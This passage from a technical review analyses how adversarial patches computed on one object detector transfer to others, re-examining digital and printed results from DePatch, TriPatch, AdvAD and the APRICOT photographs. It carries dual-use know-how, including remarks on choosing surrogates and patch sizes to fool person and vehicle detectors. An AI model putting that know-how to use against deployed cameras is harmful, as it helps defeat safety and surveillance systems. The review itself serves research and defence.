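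The weak YOLOv8 patches did not stand out in overall colour. For one of the two small models, the average red, green and blue values were within 6 levels (on a 0–255 scale) of the averages for all 280 patches, although hue and saturation differed more.

Bayer and colleagues also tested noise and grey patches, but they show these controls next to the computed patches instead of subtracting their effect. This matters most for the COCO photographs, where the computed patches lowered mAP more than they did on INRIA. Plain noise also lowered mAP on COCO but had a negligible effect on INRIA. Mid-grey patches reduced every network's performance too. Some of the larger drop on COCO therefore comes from covering people who were already hard to detect.

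The results show that a patch made for one detector and pasted into images can lower the mAP of another detector with a quite different design, at least when both were trained on COCO. The group printed none of the 280 patches, so the results do not show how often a detector would miss a person holding a printed patch in front of a camera.

### Larger and smaller surrogates

Bayer and colleagues found that, within a group of related detectors, larger networks usually produced better patches than smaller ones. This pattern held less reliably between groups. Using the same settings for every network may also have put the smaller ones at a disadvantage.

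*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, which introduces TriPatch, contains a counterexample. The researchers computed patches on Faster R-CNN and seven YOLO models, including YOLOv3 and its smaller version, YOLOv3-tiny, and tested every patch on every detector. Unfortunately, the headings of their results table put the surrogates in the columns, while the text puts them in the rows.

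The patch from YOLOv3-tiny generally transferred better than the one from YOLOv3, whichever labelling is correct. If the text is right, the tiny model's patch was stronger on five of the six other detectors with INRIA photographs and on all six with COCO photographs. If the headings are right, it was stronger on all six with both. Under the text's labelling, most of the differences are only 4 to 8 points of mAP, so a repeat with new patches could change some of them. But the results don't support the idea that the larger surrogate always transfers better.

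A patch computed on a small surrogate can also work against a much larger victim. In *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (conference paper, 2023), Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas computed a patch to hide cars from a drone's camera. Their surrogate was YOLOv5 Small, with 7.2 million parameters, and one victim was YOLOv5 Large, with 46.5 million. They had trained both on VisDrone, a collection of drone photographs.

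The pasted patch hid 78.1% of the cars that YOLOv5 Small had detected. It hid 75.7% from a second copy of the small model that had started from different weights. On two copies of YOLOv5 Large, the rates were 79.0% and 69.0%. Shrestha and colleagues consider all these differences to be within the variation between repeated runs. They think the patch transferred because the two sizes have similar detection layers and respond to similar features.

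Most of the patch's effect on the surrogate comes from its computed pattern rather than from covering part of the image. In white-box tests on YOLOv5 Small, a random patch lowered AP for cars from 0.87 to 0.70, while a computed patch lowered it to 0.27. The researchers did not test a patch computed on the large model against the small one, so their results do not show which size makes the better surrogate. They left printed patches and transfer to other detector families for later work.

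### Between the YOLO and R-CNN families

In *DePatch*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared older and newer YOLO versions with three other detectors. While optimising the patch, they made random blocks of it transparent so that no part of the pattern depended too heavily on the rest. They also made a tiled version that repeats seamlessly across clothing. For comparison, they included AdvTexture, an earlier clothing pattern.

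The table gives AP for "person" with patches pasted onto INRIA photographs. The group used each detector's confident boxes on the clean photographs as ground truth, so AP without a patch would be close to 100.

| Patch and surrogate | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTexture, YOLOv2 | 36.5 | 88.0 | 90.7 | 75.5 | 70.9 | 71.1 |
| DePatch, YOLOv2 | 20.1 | 32.1 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
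| DePatch tiled, YOLOv2 | 24.6 | 27.9 | 52.7 | 40.0 | 51.5 | 45.2 |
| DePatch, YOLOv5 | 38.6 | 56.2 | 40.3 | 53.7 | 51.5 | 64.7 |
| DePatch tiled, YOLOv5 | 35.4 | 39.9 | 35.8 | 39.1 | 47.7 | 40.4 |
| DePatch, Faster R-CNN | 35.0 | 25.7 | 39.4 | 22.9 | 25.9 | 29.0 |
| DePatch tiled, Faster R-CNN | 43.9 | 50.5 | 50.3 | 28.8 | 35.3 | 36.7 |

Cheng and colleagues write that their patches transfer very well within the YOLO family or within the R-CNN family, and less well between them. The results for their untiled YOLOv2 patch fit this claim on YOLOv3 but hardly on YOLOv5. The results for the untiled YOLOv5 patch do not fit it, since that patch lowered AP slightly more on Faster R-CNN than on YOLOv3.

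The untiled Faster R-CNN patch transferred between the families with little loss. It reduced YOLOv5's AP to 39.4, slightly below the 40.3 with YOLOv5's own patch. It also worked far better on RetinaNet than the untiled YOLO patches did, although RetinaNet is a one-stage detector like YOLO. RetinaNet usually has the same kind of backbone and feature pyramid as Faster R-CNN, which may matter more here than the number of stages.

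AdvTexture lost most of its effect on other detectors and did worst on the two newer YOLO versions. Cheng and colleagues say it lost nearly all its effectiveness. That seems right for YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, but it is harder to judge for the R-CNN detectors because the transfer test has no control patch. The only relevant control is a noise patch on YOLOv2, which left an AP of 96.1. Using that baseline, the corrected ratio on YOLOv2 is 0.80 for the untiled Faster R-CNN patch and 0.76 for the untiled YOLOv5 patch, so the Faster R-CNN patch transferred slightly better despite coming from a different detector family.

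The text and table headings in TriPatch conflict over which detectors the patches were trained on and which they were tested on. If the text is correct, the results again suggest that patches transfer better from Faster R-CNN to YOLO than the reverse. On INRIA photographs, the Faster R-CNN patch left the seven YOLO models with an mAP between 1.2 and 36.9, while the YOLO patches left Faster R-CNN with 32.2 to 44.3. If the headings are correct, these two ranges are swapped and the YOLO patches transferred better.

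The text's version is more plausible. If the headings were right, the YOLOv2 patch would have beaten every other detector's own patch on INRIA photographs, and would have left YOLOv4 with an mAP of 0.08, compared with 18.87 for YOLOv4's own patch. Either way, there are reasons to be cautious about the table. The researchers write that their attacks were generally more effective on INRIA than on COCO, but all eight white-box scores in the table are lower on COCO, which would mean the attacks worked better there. They also used no control patch.

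The next table compares three digital studies of transfer between the families. Each cell gives the range of AP (or mAP) under attack, so lower numbers mean stronger patches.

| Study | YOLO patches on Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN's own patches | Faster R-CNN patches on YOLO | YOLO models' own patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 21.1–31.5 | 23.5–24.5 | 22.6–57.6 | 10.7–17.8 |
| Cheng and colleagues, untiled | 53.7–55.0 | 22.9 | 25.7–39.4 | 20.1–40.3 |
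| Cheng and colleagues, tiled | 39.1–40.0 | 28.8 | 43.9–50.5 | 24.6–35.8 |
| TriPatch, INRIA, text's labelling | 32.2–44.3 | 28.4 | 1.2–36.9 | 0.9–18.9 |

Wu and colleagues found that YOLO patches transferred better to Faster R-CNN than the other way round. The untiled DePatch results show the opposite, but tiling removes most of the difference. With the same detectors and photographs, tiling strengthened the YOLOv2 patch against Faster R-CNN (from 55.0 to 40.0) and weakened the Faster R-CNN patch against YOLOv2 (from 35.0 to 43.9). The direction in which patches transfer better therefore depends at least partly on how researchers optimise them.

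Several other design choices could contribute to the conflict:

- Wu and colleagues computed their Faster R-CNN patches on unusually small images, which may have made them less effective on YOLO.
- They optimised and scored the patches on COCO, while Cheng and colleagues used INRIA, with its whole pedestrians.
- They scored the detectors against hand-drawn boxes, so AP without a patch was between 64 and 82. The other two studies scored each detector against its own clean output.
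- The YOLO versions differ, and so do the losses. TriPatch, for instance, also rewards boxes that are in the wrong place.

Studies that count failures show more consistently that YOLO patches transfer poorly to Faster R-CNN. Niederhut's shirts printed with YOLO patches never hid the wearer from it. Huang and colleagues report success rates of 3.81% to 29.90% for clothing patterns computed on YOLO models and tested on Faster R-CNN, compared with 87.05% from YOLOv5 to YOLOv2.

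### A patch computed on two detectors at once

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, computed one patch, AdvAD, on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. The pattern therefore had to affect both detectors, which might make it more likely to affect a third. SSD was the only detector tested that they had not used to compute the patch, so the results on the other two are white-box.

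The group pasted patches onto objects in COCO photographs and reports mAP over all classes. The table includes the grey control, the other combinations of surrogates, and a patch they computed on YOLOv5 alone with an earlier method, AdvPatch.

| Patch computed on | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain grey) | 58.89 | 46.95 | 56.89 |
| YOLOv5 alone (AdvPatch) | 25.24 | 33.57 | 37.47 |
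| YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.09 | 33.87 | 21.00 |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.15 | 28.30 | 29.03 |
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN (AdvAD) | 23.61 | 29.27 | 32.08 |
| All three | 22.91 | 29.40 | 30.65 |

On SSD, AdvAD lowered mAP by 24.8 points more than the grey patch did. Zhu and colleagues give no result for a patch optimised on SSD alone, but they optimised two patches on pairs of detectors that include SSD. The corrected ratio is 0.69 relative to the stronger of these two patches and 0.89 relative to the weaker. Either way, most of the effect transferred to SSD, which was not used to optimise AdvAD.

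Adding surrogates did not always make a patch stronger. The patch from YOLOv5 and SSD was no better against Faster R-CNN than the patch from YOLOv5 alone, and it was worse against YOLOv5. Its optimisation seems to have concentrated on SSD, against which it was by far the strongest patch. Adding SSD as a surrogate to the AdvAD pair lowered SSD's own mAP by less than two points.

### Transformers as surrogates and victims

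RT-DETR patches transferred badly in the comparison by Bayer and colleagues, but this may not hold for transformer detectors in general. Huang and colleagues computed patterns on Deformable DETR, another transformer detector, and these succeeded against YOLO models in 74.10% to 74.67% of cases. Patterns computed on YOLO models succeeded against Deformable DETR in 16.19% to 61.90% of cases, which is higher than their rates against Faster R-CNN.

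The two studies differ in their patches and training images as well as their choice of transformer. Huang and colleagues optimised a texture for whole garments, using photographs and rendered 3D figures, whereas Bayer and colleagues optimised a square patch on photographs alone. The RT-DETR patches were also weak on RT-DETR itself, so their poor results on other detectors are weak evidence of how a strong RT-DETR patch would transfer.

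Direct attacks on transformer detectors can work well. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, computed a patch on each of eleven models over 500 rounds and pasted it onto photographs of single people. They first covered the same area with a grey square and kept only the photographs in which the model still found the person. Their success rate is the share of those photographs in which the patch made the model miss the person.

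The white-box success rate of the patches was 61.9% against RT-DETRv2, a successor of RT-DETR, compared with 78.3% against the convolutional YOLO11s. The group also tested open-vocabulary detectors, which look for objects the user names in words. Two sizes of Grounding DINO, a transformer model, failed in 54.9% and 63.6% of the photographs, while YOLO-World failed in only 18.2%. These white-box results show that patches can fool RT-DETRv2 and Grounding DINO, but they don't measure transfer.

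Failures here include misplaced boxes as well as missing ones. The larger Grounding DINO failed in 54.9% of cases, but it produced no box at all in only 29.9%. In the remaining failures, it placed a box on the patch or somewhere else that did not match the person.

The clearest evidence of resistance to transfer comes from attacks without patches. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) altered whole images and tested them on detectors trained on COCO. They left out patches because a visible patch disturbs an image in a different way from a faint change to every pixel, and left out physical attacks because printing, light and camera angle are hard to standardise.

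The next table shows the percentage of its clean mAP each detector lost. EBAD is designed to make a detector mislabel objects, while OSFD distorts the features that a detector extracts from them.

| Detector and backbone | EBAD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 36.0 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 47.4 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
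| Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 16.7 | 77.6 | 99.4 (white-box) |
| YOLOX, CSPNet | 10.9 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 4.4 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

Winter and colleagues conclude that modern attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors. Their results support this for DINO, but not for every detector that uses a transformer. DETR, which predicts boxes with a transformer but has a convolutional ResNet-50 backbone, lost about as much mAP as FCOS, which has no transformer. Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone, Swin-T, still lost 77.6% to the OSFD attack transferred from Faster R-CNN.

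DINO uses transformers for both parts, but it is also newer and more accurate, and it has a larger backbone, Swin-L. Any of these differences could explain its resistance. Winter and colleagues add that the newest detectors may look more robust partly because they never served as surrogates. The OSFD results suggest that the backbone is one factor, since DINO lost more than twice as much mAP when the surrogate also had a Swin backbone.

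These figures are not a substitute for patch transfer rates, because a patch makes large changes in one small area, while EBAD and OSFD make smaller changes across the whole image. A network might resist one kind of change better than the other.

### The printed tests

Most of the transfer claims above rest on digital scores, even in papers that also include printed tests. Cheng and colleagues printed posters, filmed three people with them, and took 108 frames per condition, 36 of each person. Their DePatch posters succeeded 80% of the time overall. They also printed the patch of Thys and colleagues, who had not quantified their own physical results. It succeeded 13% of the time overall, 59% of the time at 3 metres and never at 4.5 metres.

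The group used YOLOv2 as both the surrogate for these patches and their main test detector, and they report no separate results for printed patches on other detectors. The counts are therefore best read as white-box rates. The group also did not film anyone with a control poster.

The TriPatch researchers printed a patch 24 centimetres square and ran 20 trials at each combination of three distances and three angles, 180 in all. They do not name the detector in their description of these trials, so the results are not evidence of transfer. They also used no printed control, and their longest distance, 1.5 metres, was the shortest that Cheng and colleagues tested. Zhu and colleagues photographed printed AdvAD patches indoors and outdoors, but they show example pictures without counting successes. They tested their claim that the patches transfer between detectors against a grey control digitally,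 but made no comparable measurement with printed patches.

Huang and colleagues report a physical success rate of 74.8% on YOLOv5. Their paper presents the physical trials separately from the transfer tests, so the rates for Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR were probably not measured on photographed clothing. *Vision Transformers* (2025) describes moving patches from convolutional person detectors to transformer-based image classifiers and leaves printed tests to future work.

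The closest thing to a printed transfer test on the newest detectors is a by-product of the study by Liang and colleagues. Their images include photographs of people wearing shirts printed with adversarial patterns that other researchers had optimised against older detectors. YOLO11s, YOLO26s, RT-DETRv2, YOLO-World and both sizes of Grounding DINO each detected the person in all 41 test photographs.

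The detector had no misses in 41 photographs, but the shirts' true success rate could still be as high as 7%. Liang and colleagues also did not run the older surrogates on the same photographs, so some of the shirts might have failed against those models too.

The newer detectors could still be fooled in these photographs. When the group digitally pasted a patch computed on YOLO11s over the same people, YOLO11s missed the person in every photograph where it had detected them behind a grey square. With its own patch, RT-DETRv2 missed the person in 75.6% of photographs, but YOLO-World did so in only 2.5%.

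## The APRICOT photographs of printed patches

Most printed tests use hiding patches, and few include enough patches, places and detectors to give a general transfer rate. Braunegg and colleagues at the MITRE Corporation collected APRICOT, a public set of 1,011 photographs of printed creation patches. They computed patches on three detectors and tested every patch on all three, first pasted digitally into images and then printed and photographed. For each detector used to compute patches, the results therefore include a white-box rate and two transfer rates, for both digital and printed patches.

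### Sixty patches and twenty photographers

The surrogates were Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, RetinaNet with ResNet-50 and a feature pyramid, and SSD with MobileNet. All three came from a public library with weights trained on COCO. For each detector, the group computed one round and one square patch for each of ten classes: apple, backpack, bottle, cat, clock, laptop, microwave, person, potted plant and suitcase. They adapted the code that Chen and colleagues had written for stop signs, removing its limits on shape and colour.

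The APRICOT group printed the patches 10 inches wide on heavy matte card. The SSD patches had 256 by 256 pixels and the others 600 by 600, a difference they assumed would be negligible at that size. This seems reasonable for most of the photographs. A patch that fills 2% of a photograph is only about 100 pixels wide once the photograph is shrunk to 800 by 600, so most of the fine detail in either kind of patch is lost.

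Twenty volunteers photographed the prints with their phones in the summer of 2019. Each received three patches at random and took them to at least five public places, indoors and outdoors, varying the distance, angle and composition. The collection has between 10 and 42 photographs of each patch, with a median of 15. The card is visibly bent in about a quarter of the photographs. Three annotators later judged the camera angle by eye, because nobody had measured it at the time. They placed 39.1% of the photographs within 5 degrees of head-on, 59.5% between 5 and 45 degrees, and 1.5% beyond 45 degrees.

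Twenty volunteers photographed three patches each, which accounts for all 60 patches, so each patch had only one photographer. A patch may have done badly because its photographer tended to stand far away. Photographs of the same patch are also not independent. For a rate of 17% in 344 photographs of 20 patches, the usual margin of error is 4 percentage points, but a correlation of just 0.1 between photographs of the same patch would raise it to more than 6.

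### The scoring rules

A detection counts as a fooling event only if it overlaps the patch's box by at least 0.10 and has a confidence above 0.30. Braunegg and colleagues also discard any detection more than twice as large as the patch's box, because otherwise detecting a bench would count as a fooling event for a patch lying on it. Raising the required overlap to 0.50 lowered the rates only slightly.

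The size rule cannot exclude every real object. If a patch leans against a handbag of about the same size, a correct detection of the handbag can count as a fooling event. This was probably a bigger problem in the digital test, where the patches were larger and the backgrounds were COCO images, which contain many objects the detectors were trained to detect. When the group scored the photographs, they had no labels for ordinary objects. Braunegg and colleagues include such labels in the public release, so a later study could exclude the real objects directly.

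### Nine pairings of surrogate and victim

For the digital test, the group pasted each patch into 15 COCO images, for a total of 300 images per surrogate. The table gives the share of images with at least one fooling event. The "any class" rows count all fooling events, targeted or not, and the paper calls this the untargeted rate.

| Patches computed on | Fooling events counted | Faster R-CNN, pasted | SSD, pasted | RetinaNet, pasted | Faster R-CNN, photographed | SSD, photographed | RetinaNet, photographed |
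|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Targeted | 50% | 4% | 37% | 17% | 0% | 5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Any class | 89% | 64% | 84% | 43% | 15% | 34% |
| SSD | Targeted | 8% | 23% | 7% | 14% | 6% | 4% |
| SSD | Any class | 71% | 70% | 67% | 39% | 20% | 30% |
| RetinaNet | Targeted | 14% | 1% | 39% | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| RetinaNet | Any class | 72% | 62% | 78% | 33% | 15% | 29% |

A direct reading of the table shows that targeted success drops sharply in the photographs. The success rate of Faster R-CNN patches falls from 50% to 17% on Faster R-CNN itself, from 37% to 5% on RetinaNet, and from 4% to 0% on SSD.

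However, the change of detector does not explain the low rate on RetinaNet, because RetinaNet's own patches did no better. RetinaNet reported the intended object in 3% of photographs of its own patches (about 10 of 336) and 5% of photographs of the Faster R-CNN patches (about 17 of 344). These counts are too small to rank the two sets of patches.

The patches made to attack SSD fooled Faster R-CNN in 14% of photographs and SSD in 6%, whereas in the digital test they fooled SSD more often. The difference comes from the small patches. When the patch filled less than a tenth of the photograph, Faster R-CNN reported the intended class in 11% of cases and SSD in 1%. SSD reported the intended class roughly 20 times in total, and about 17 of those were in the 34 photographs where the patch filled at least a tenth of the image. SSD is weak at detecting small objects, which made it miss distant stop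 signs but also protects it from small creation patches.

The any-class rates in the photographs depend more on the victim than on the surrogate. They range from 33% to 43% on Faster R-CNN, from 29% to 34% on RetinaNet and from 15% to 20% on SSD. An attacker gains little by computing the patch on the victim itself. It adds 4 points over the SSD patches on Faster R-CNN, and on RetinaNet it does slightly worse than either other surrogate. Either these patches transfer almost perfectly, or much of the rate has little to do with the detector they were computed on.

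### How much of the collapse is patch size

The pasted patches filled 5 to 25% of the image. The photographed ones generally filled about 2%, below the 5% minimum used in the optimisation. Braunegg and colleagues note that larger patches work better and that the photographs are unevenly distributed across patch sizes, but their main comparison does not adjust for patch size.

They do give results by size, with "small" meaning less than 10% of the image. Of the 1,011 photographs, 947 are in this group, compared with about a third of the pasted images. Here are the rates for small patches only:

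| Small patches computed on | Fooling events counted | Faster R-CNN, pasted | SSD, pasted | RetinaNet, pasted | Faster R-CNN, photographed | SSD, photographed | RetinaNet, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Targeted | 7% | 0% | 5% | 15% | 0% | 4% |
| Faster R-CNN | Any class | 80% | 31% | 70% | 41% | 15% | 34% |
| SSD | Targeted | 5% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| SSD | Any class | 62% | 53% | 66% | 34% | 14% | 27% |
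| RetinaNet | Targeted | 2% | 0% | 5% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| RetinaNet | Any class | 77% | 35% | 61% | 33% | 13% | 27% |

Most of the sharp drop in targeted success disappears when patches of similar size are compared. On Faster R-CNN, small photographed patches did as well as small pasted ones or better. Those made for Faster R-CNN itself succeeded 15% of the time when photographed and 7% when pasted. On RetinaNet, the rates for Faster R-CNN patches were 4% when photographed and 5% when pasted. Braunegg and colleagues write that patches become less effective when photographed, but their results grouped by size show no such loss for targeted detections by Faster R-CNN.

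The raw comparison is misleading because it doesn't account for the photographs' mix of sizes. Weighting the pasted results by that mix lowers the white-box rate for Faster R-CNN patches from 50% to about 9%, which is below the 17% in photographs. The rate for SSD patches falls from 23% to 6%, the same as in photographs. The rate for RetinaNet patches falls from 39% to about 7.5%, compared with 3% in photographs, so some loss may remain for RetinaNet.

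These results give no sign that printing and photographing ruined the targeted attack on Faster R-CNN, since the patches were already weak at small sizes as digital files. The results also don't show that printing improves a patch, because the 7% is only 7 images out of 100, one volunteer chose the scenes for each patch, and the backgrounds differ.

The any-class rates fall from 80% to 41% for Faster R-CNN's own small patches, and by similar proportions elsewhere. Size may explain part of the drop, because the small pasted patches filled 5 to 10% of the image and were usually larger than the photographed ones in the same group. Size can make a large difference. SSD reacted to 31% of the small pasted Faster R-CNN patches and to 83% of those filling 10 to 20% of the image. Pasting the patches at 2% of the image would separate the effects of size and printing, but the researchers did not test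 that size.

Size also affects which surrogate looks best to an attacker. Braunegg and colleagues write that an attacker can develop a patch digitally and have some confidence in how it will do in the real world. Over the nine pairings, the correlation between the targeted success rates of pasted and photographed patches is about 0.5. It falls to about 0.1 without the pairing of Faster R-CNN patches with Faster R-CNN. An attacker using the full digital results to target an unknown Faster R-CNN would choose RetinaNet as the surrogate (14%) over SSD (8%). In photographs, the RetinaNet patches succeeded 1% of the time and the SSD patches 14%.

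When the pasted patches are small, the SSD patches outperform the RetinaNet ones on Faster R-CNN, as they do in the photographs, and the correlation over the nine pairings rises to about 0.75. The digital rates are all between 0% and 7%, so a few images could change the order. Still, the advice to test digitally makes more sense if the attacker tests patches at the size they will appear in the camera's image.

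### Groups too small to use

The paper's results for larger photographed patches are based on few photographs. Faster R-CNN detected the intended object in all 11 photographs where one of its own patches filled at least a tenth of the frame, nine of medium size and two large. The other medium and large groups have between 3 and 22 photographs, and one or two volunteers who preferred close-ups could have taken most of them.

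In the smallest group, the two large photographs of Faster R-CNN patches, RetinaNet is listed with a targeted fooling rate of 100% and an any-class fooling rate of 0%. These results cannot both be correct, because every targeted fooling event also counts toward the any-class rate.

The same caution applies to camera angle. Braunegg and colleagues write that severely angled patches were by far the best at causing fooling events of any class, but only 15 photographs have such an angle. Faster R-CNN reacted to seven of the nine that show Faster R-CNN patches and one of the five that show RetinaNet patches. The comparison between head-on and moderately angled photographs uses far more data. Faster R-CNN's targeted rate on its own patches was 21% head-on and 16% at a moderate angle. Some loss was to be expected, because the optimisation had rotated the patches within the image plane but never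 slanted them.

APRICOT has enough photographs to compare patch shapes, but too few patches. Round Faster R-CNN patches caused fooling events on Faster R-CNN in 59% of photographs, and square ones in only 26%. In the pasted test, square patches had the higher rate, at 95% against 84%. Each shape has only ten patches per surrogate, and each patch had its own photographers, so the reversal could reflect who photographed each patch and where.

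### What a plain card would have done

APRICOT has no control prints, so there is no way to calculate a corrected ratio for its patches.

In the photographs, a patch's outline seems to affect which class detectors report. They labelled round patches mostly as kites and umbrellas, and sometimes as frisbees, sports balls or doughnuts. They labelled square patches as televisions, handbags, books and kites.

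Another of the group's experiments supports this. They retrained a Faster R-CNN to find patches, using synthetic images with patches pasted on. Its AP for finding the APRICOT prints, under the usual overlap rule, was as high as 94.3 when the training patches were computed patterns and 93.6 when they were random noise. The prints therefore stand out even to a network that has learned nothing about computed patterns, and Braunegg and colleagues conclude that shape, colour and strong texture are enough to find them. The experiment doesn't show that a noise print would produce false kite detections.

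*DisPatch* provides an accidental substitute for a control. It tested several defences on the 873 APRICOT test photographs, including one from *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which blacks out regions that have little in common with their surroundings and respond differently to image compression. Faster R-CNN and SSD still reported objects in some of the blacked-out areas.

| Detector | Any class, original | Any class, blacked out | Targeted, original | Targeted, blacked out |
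|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 58.9% | 39.8% | 17.1% | 3.7% |
| SSD | 31.5% | 30.1% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| RetinaNet | 36.8% | 31.6% | 5.9% | 0.7% |

Blacking out the patches hardly changed the any-class rate on SSD and lowered it by only 5 points on RetinaNet. On Faster R-CNN the rate fell by 19 points, so the pattern evidently contributes to the rate there. Another defence that fills patches with black, introduced in *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021), raised SSD's rate from 31.5% to 43.7%.

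This is a rough control at best. The defence misses some patches and only partly covers others, so the remaining detections may include reactions to the original pattern. A flat black shape also differs from a card in natural light. Some detections may be of real objects near the patch, which would be counted both with and without the defence. Still, the numbers make it hard to treat an any-class rate of 30% as evidence that a computed pattern transferred.

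The targeted rates are much better evidence of the pattern's effect, since they mostly vanish without it. But a targeted detection may not exploit a weakness peculiar to neural networks. Braunegg and colleagues noticed that some patches contain areas that closely resemble the target, such as apple-like shapes in a patch for "apple". They argue that such a patch can still be adversarial if it draws a stronger response from the detector than a real object would. The resemblance matters for transfer because any detector trained to detect apples would probably respond to a recognisable picture of one.

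### Later work with the photographs

Most later studies have used APRICOT to test defences. Liu and colleagues added APRICOT-Mask, which marks the exact pixels of every patch. Three annotators drew the outlines, and Liu's group derived tighter boxes from them. They made the masks to train software that finds and removes patches, but the masks would also allow a better analysis of patch size. Braunegg and colleagues measured a patch's size by its box, which overstates the size of round patches because a circle seen head-on fills only 79% of its box.

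The defence studies also contain some transfer results, because they report success rates without a defence and used other copies of the detectors. Liu and colleagues ran the 138 photographs in APRICOT's development set, the smaller part of the collection, through a Faster R-CNN from a different library, which also had a ResNet-50 backbone but with a feature pyramid. The targeted success rate was 7.97%, or 11 photographs, over patches from all three surrogates. Braunegg and colleagues had measured 11% on their Faster R-CNN over the whole collection. The development set has only six patches, from two photographers, so the two rates are compatible.

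Their defence reduced the rate to 2.17%, or 3 of 138 photographs. Jing and colleagues later reported 2.27% for their own defence on the same set. A single photograph changes the rate by 0.72 percentage points, so the 0.1-point difference between the two defences is too small to be meaningful.

The undefended rates in *DisPatch* come from versions of Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet in another library. The paper calls the attacks white-box, but Braunegg and colleagues had computed the patches using different weights, so these are transfer rates between detectors of the same kind. Each detector seems to have received only the patches made for its own kind. The published percentages fit counts out of 299, 286 and 288 photographs, which add up to 873.

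On Faster R-CNN, the targeted rate was 17.1%, almost the same as the 17% on the original surrogate. The new weights did not weaken these patches, which matches what Wu and colleagues had found for their patches on retrained copies of Faster R-CNN. The rate rose from 3% to 5.9% on RetinaNet and fell from 6% to 1.7% on SSD, though the 1.7% represents only 5 photographs. The any-class rates were higher than the original ones on all three detectors. The scoring rule, as stated in *DisPatch*, does not discard oversized boxes, so some of this increase may come from detections of benches and tables.

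Braunegg and colleagues also ran the 873 test photographs through a fourth detector, the version of Faster R-CNN that Chen and colleagues had attacked with stop signs. None of the patches had been computed on it. Of its 4,428 detections, 273 were fooling events. These occurred in at most 31% of the photographs, somewhat below the 38% for the Faster R-CNN used as a surrogate.

None of these reruns used a YOLO model or a transformer detector, so the APRICOT rates apply to detector designs from 2015 to 2017. *DisPatch* includes YOLOv3 and the transformer detector DETR, but only for hiding patches on people. Jing and colleagues tested YOLOv8n on their own photographs of printed hiding patches. Other defence work has also concentrated on hiding patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), for example, puts its tests against creation patches in a supplement.

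Rerunning the APRICOT tests on current detectors would cost little, because the photographs and labels are free to download and no one would need to print anything. The rerun would give transfer rates from the same three surrogates, with the scenes and prints held constant. It would not show how each rate changes as the camera moves, because fixed photographs do not let a researcher vary the viewpoint of one patch within one scene, as Yuan and Zhang point out. Any-class rates would also remain ambiguous unless someone photographed plain cards in similar places.

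## Patches across different training sets

Most transfer rates in the printed tests were measured between detectors trained on the same photographs, usually those in COCO. A company that sells cameras may instead train its detector on its own footage, which an attacker cannot download. Few researchers have measured how much less effective a patch is against such a detector, and most of them changed something besides the training set at the same time.

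### Three questions about images

A transfer test can involve four collections of images: the surrogate's training set, the images used to optimise the patch, the victim's training set and the test photographs. Changing different members of this list answers different questions:

- **New test photographs.** Does a patch optimised on one collection still work in photographs from another, when surrogate and victim had the same training data?
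- **New training data for the victim.** Does the patch still work on a detector that learned from other images, when the test photographs resemble those used to optimise the patch?
- **Both changes at once.** Does the patch still work when the victim learned from other images and the test photographs are also of a new kind? An attacker who faces an unfamiliar camera is usually in this position.

Bayer and colleagues pasted patches made on INRIA into COCO photographs, but all their detectors were trained on COCO, so they tested transfer only to new photographs. The comparison of INRIA and COCO scores in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* is also between sets of test photographs. The paper attributes the stronger attacks it claims on INRIA to that collection's simple backgrounds and focus on pedestrians. If that is right, the difference comes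 from how hard people are to detect in each collection, and it does not show how well the patches work against a detector trained on other data.

### COCO-made patches on VOC and INRIA photographs

Wu and colleagues ran three tests with patches they had optimised on COCO. In each test, they digitally pasted the patches onto people and measured AP for "person" on two Faster R-CNN designs, R50-C4 and R50-FPN.

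| Test photographs | Victim trained on | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| VOC | COCO | Photographs only |
| INRIA | COCO | Photographs only |
| INRIA | VOC | Photographs and victim's training data |

Patches computed on several detectors together were the most effective and lowered AP by large margins. Wu's group concluded that the patches transfer to other image collections and to networks trained on different data. They published the AP values only as plots.

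They do give figures for VOC photographs in a related test of whether a patch made for one class also hides others. AP for "person" was 83.3 without a patch, 35.8 with a grey patch and 5.5 with the patch made to hide people. Covering part of the person accounts for more than half of the drop, but the computed pattern removed most of the remaining AP. The table does not identify the detector or its training set, so the test may have changed only the photographs or both the photographs and the training set.

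The same table suggests that the content of the optimisation images matters. The group also made patches to hide horses and buses. AP for horses was 27.9 with the horse patch, 22.7 with a plain grey patch and 8.3 with the person patch (lower is better for the attacker). The person patch lowered AP more than grey did on all 20 VOC classes, while the horse patch did so on only 10. Wu and colleagues suggest that the person patch works on so many classes because people appear alongside most other kinds of object. They did not test this, for example by optimising a patch on photographs that show people and no other objects.

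The two INRIA tests offer a better comparison of training sets, because they used the same patches and photographs and changed only the victim's training data. The detectors trained on COCO were more robust than those trained on VOC. If shared training data makes patches transfer, the patches should have worked best on the COCO-trained victims, because the surrogates were also trained on COCO.

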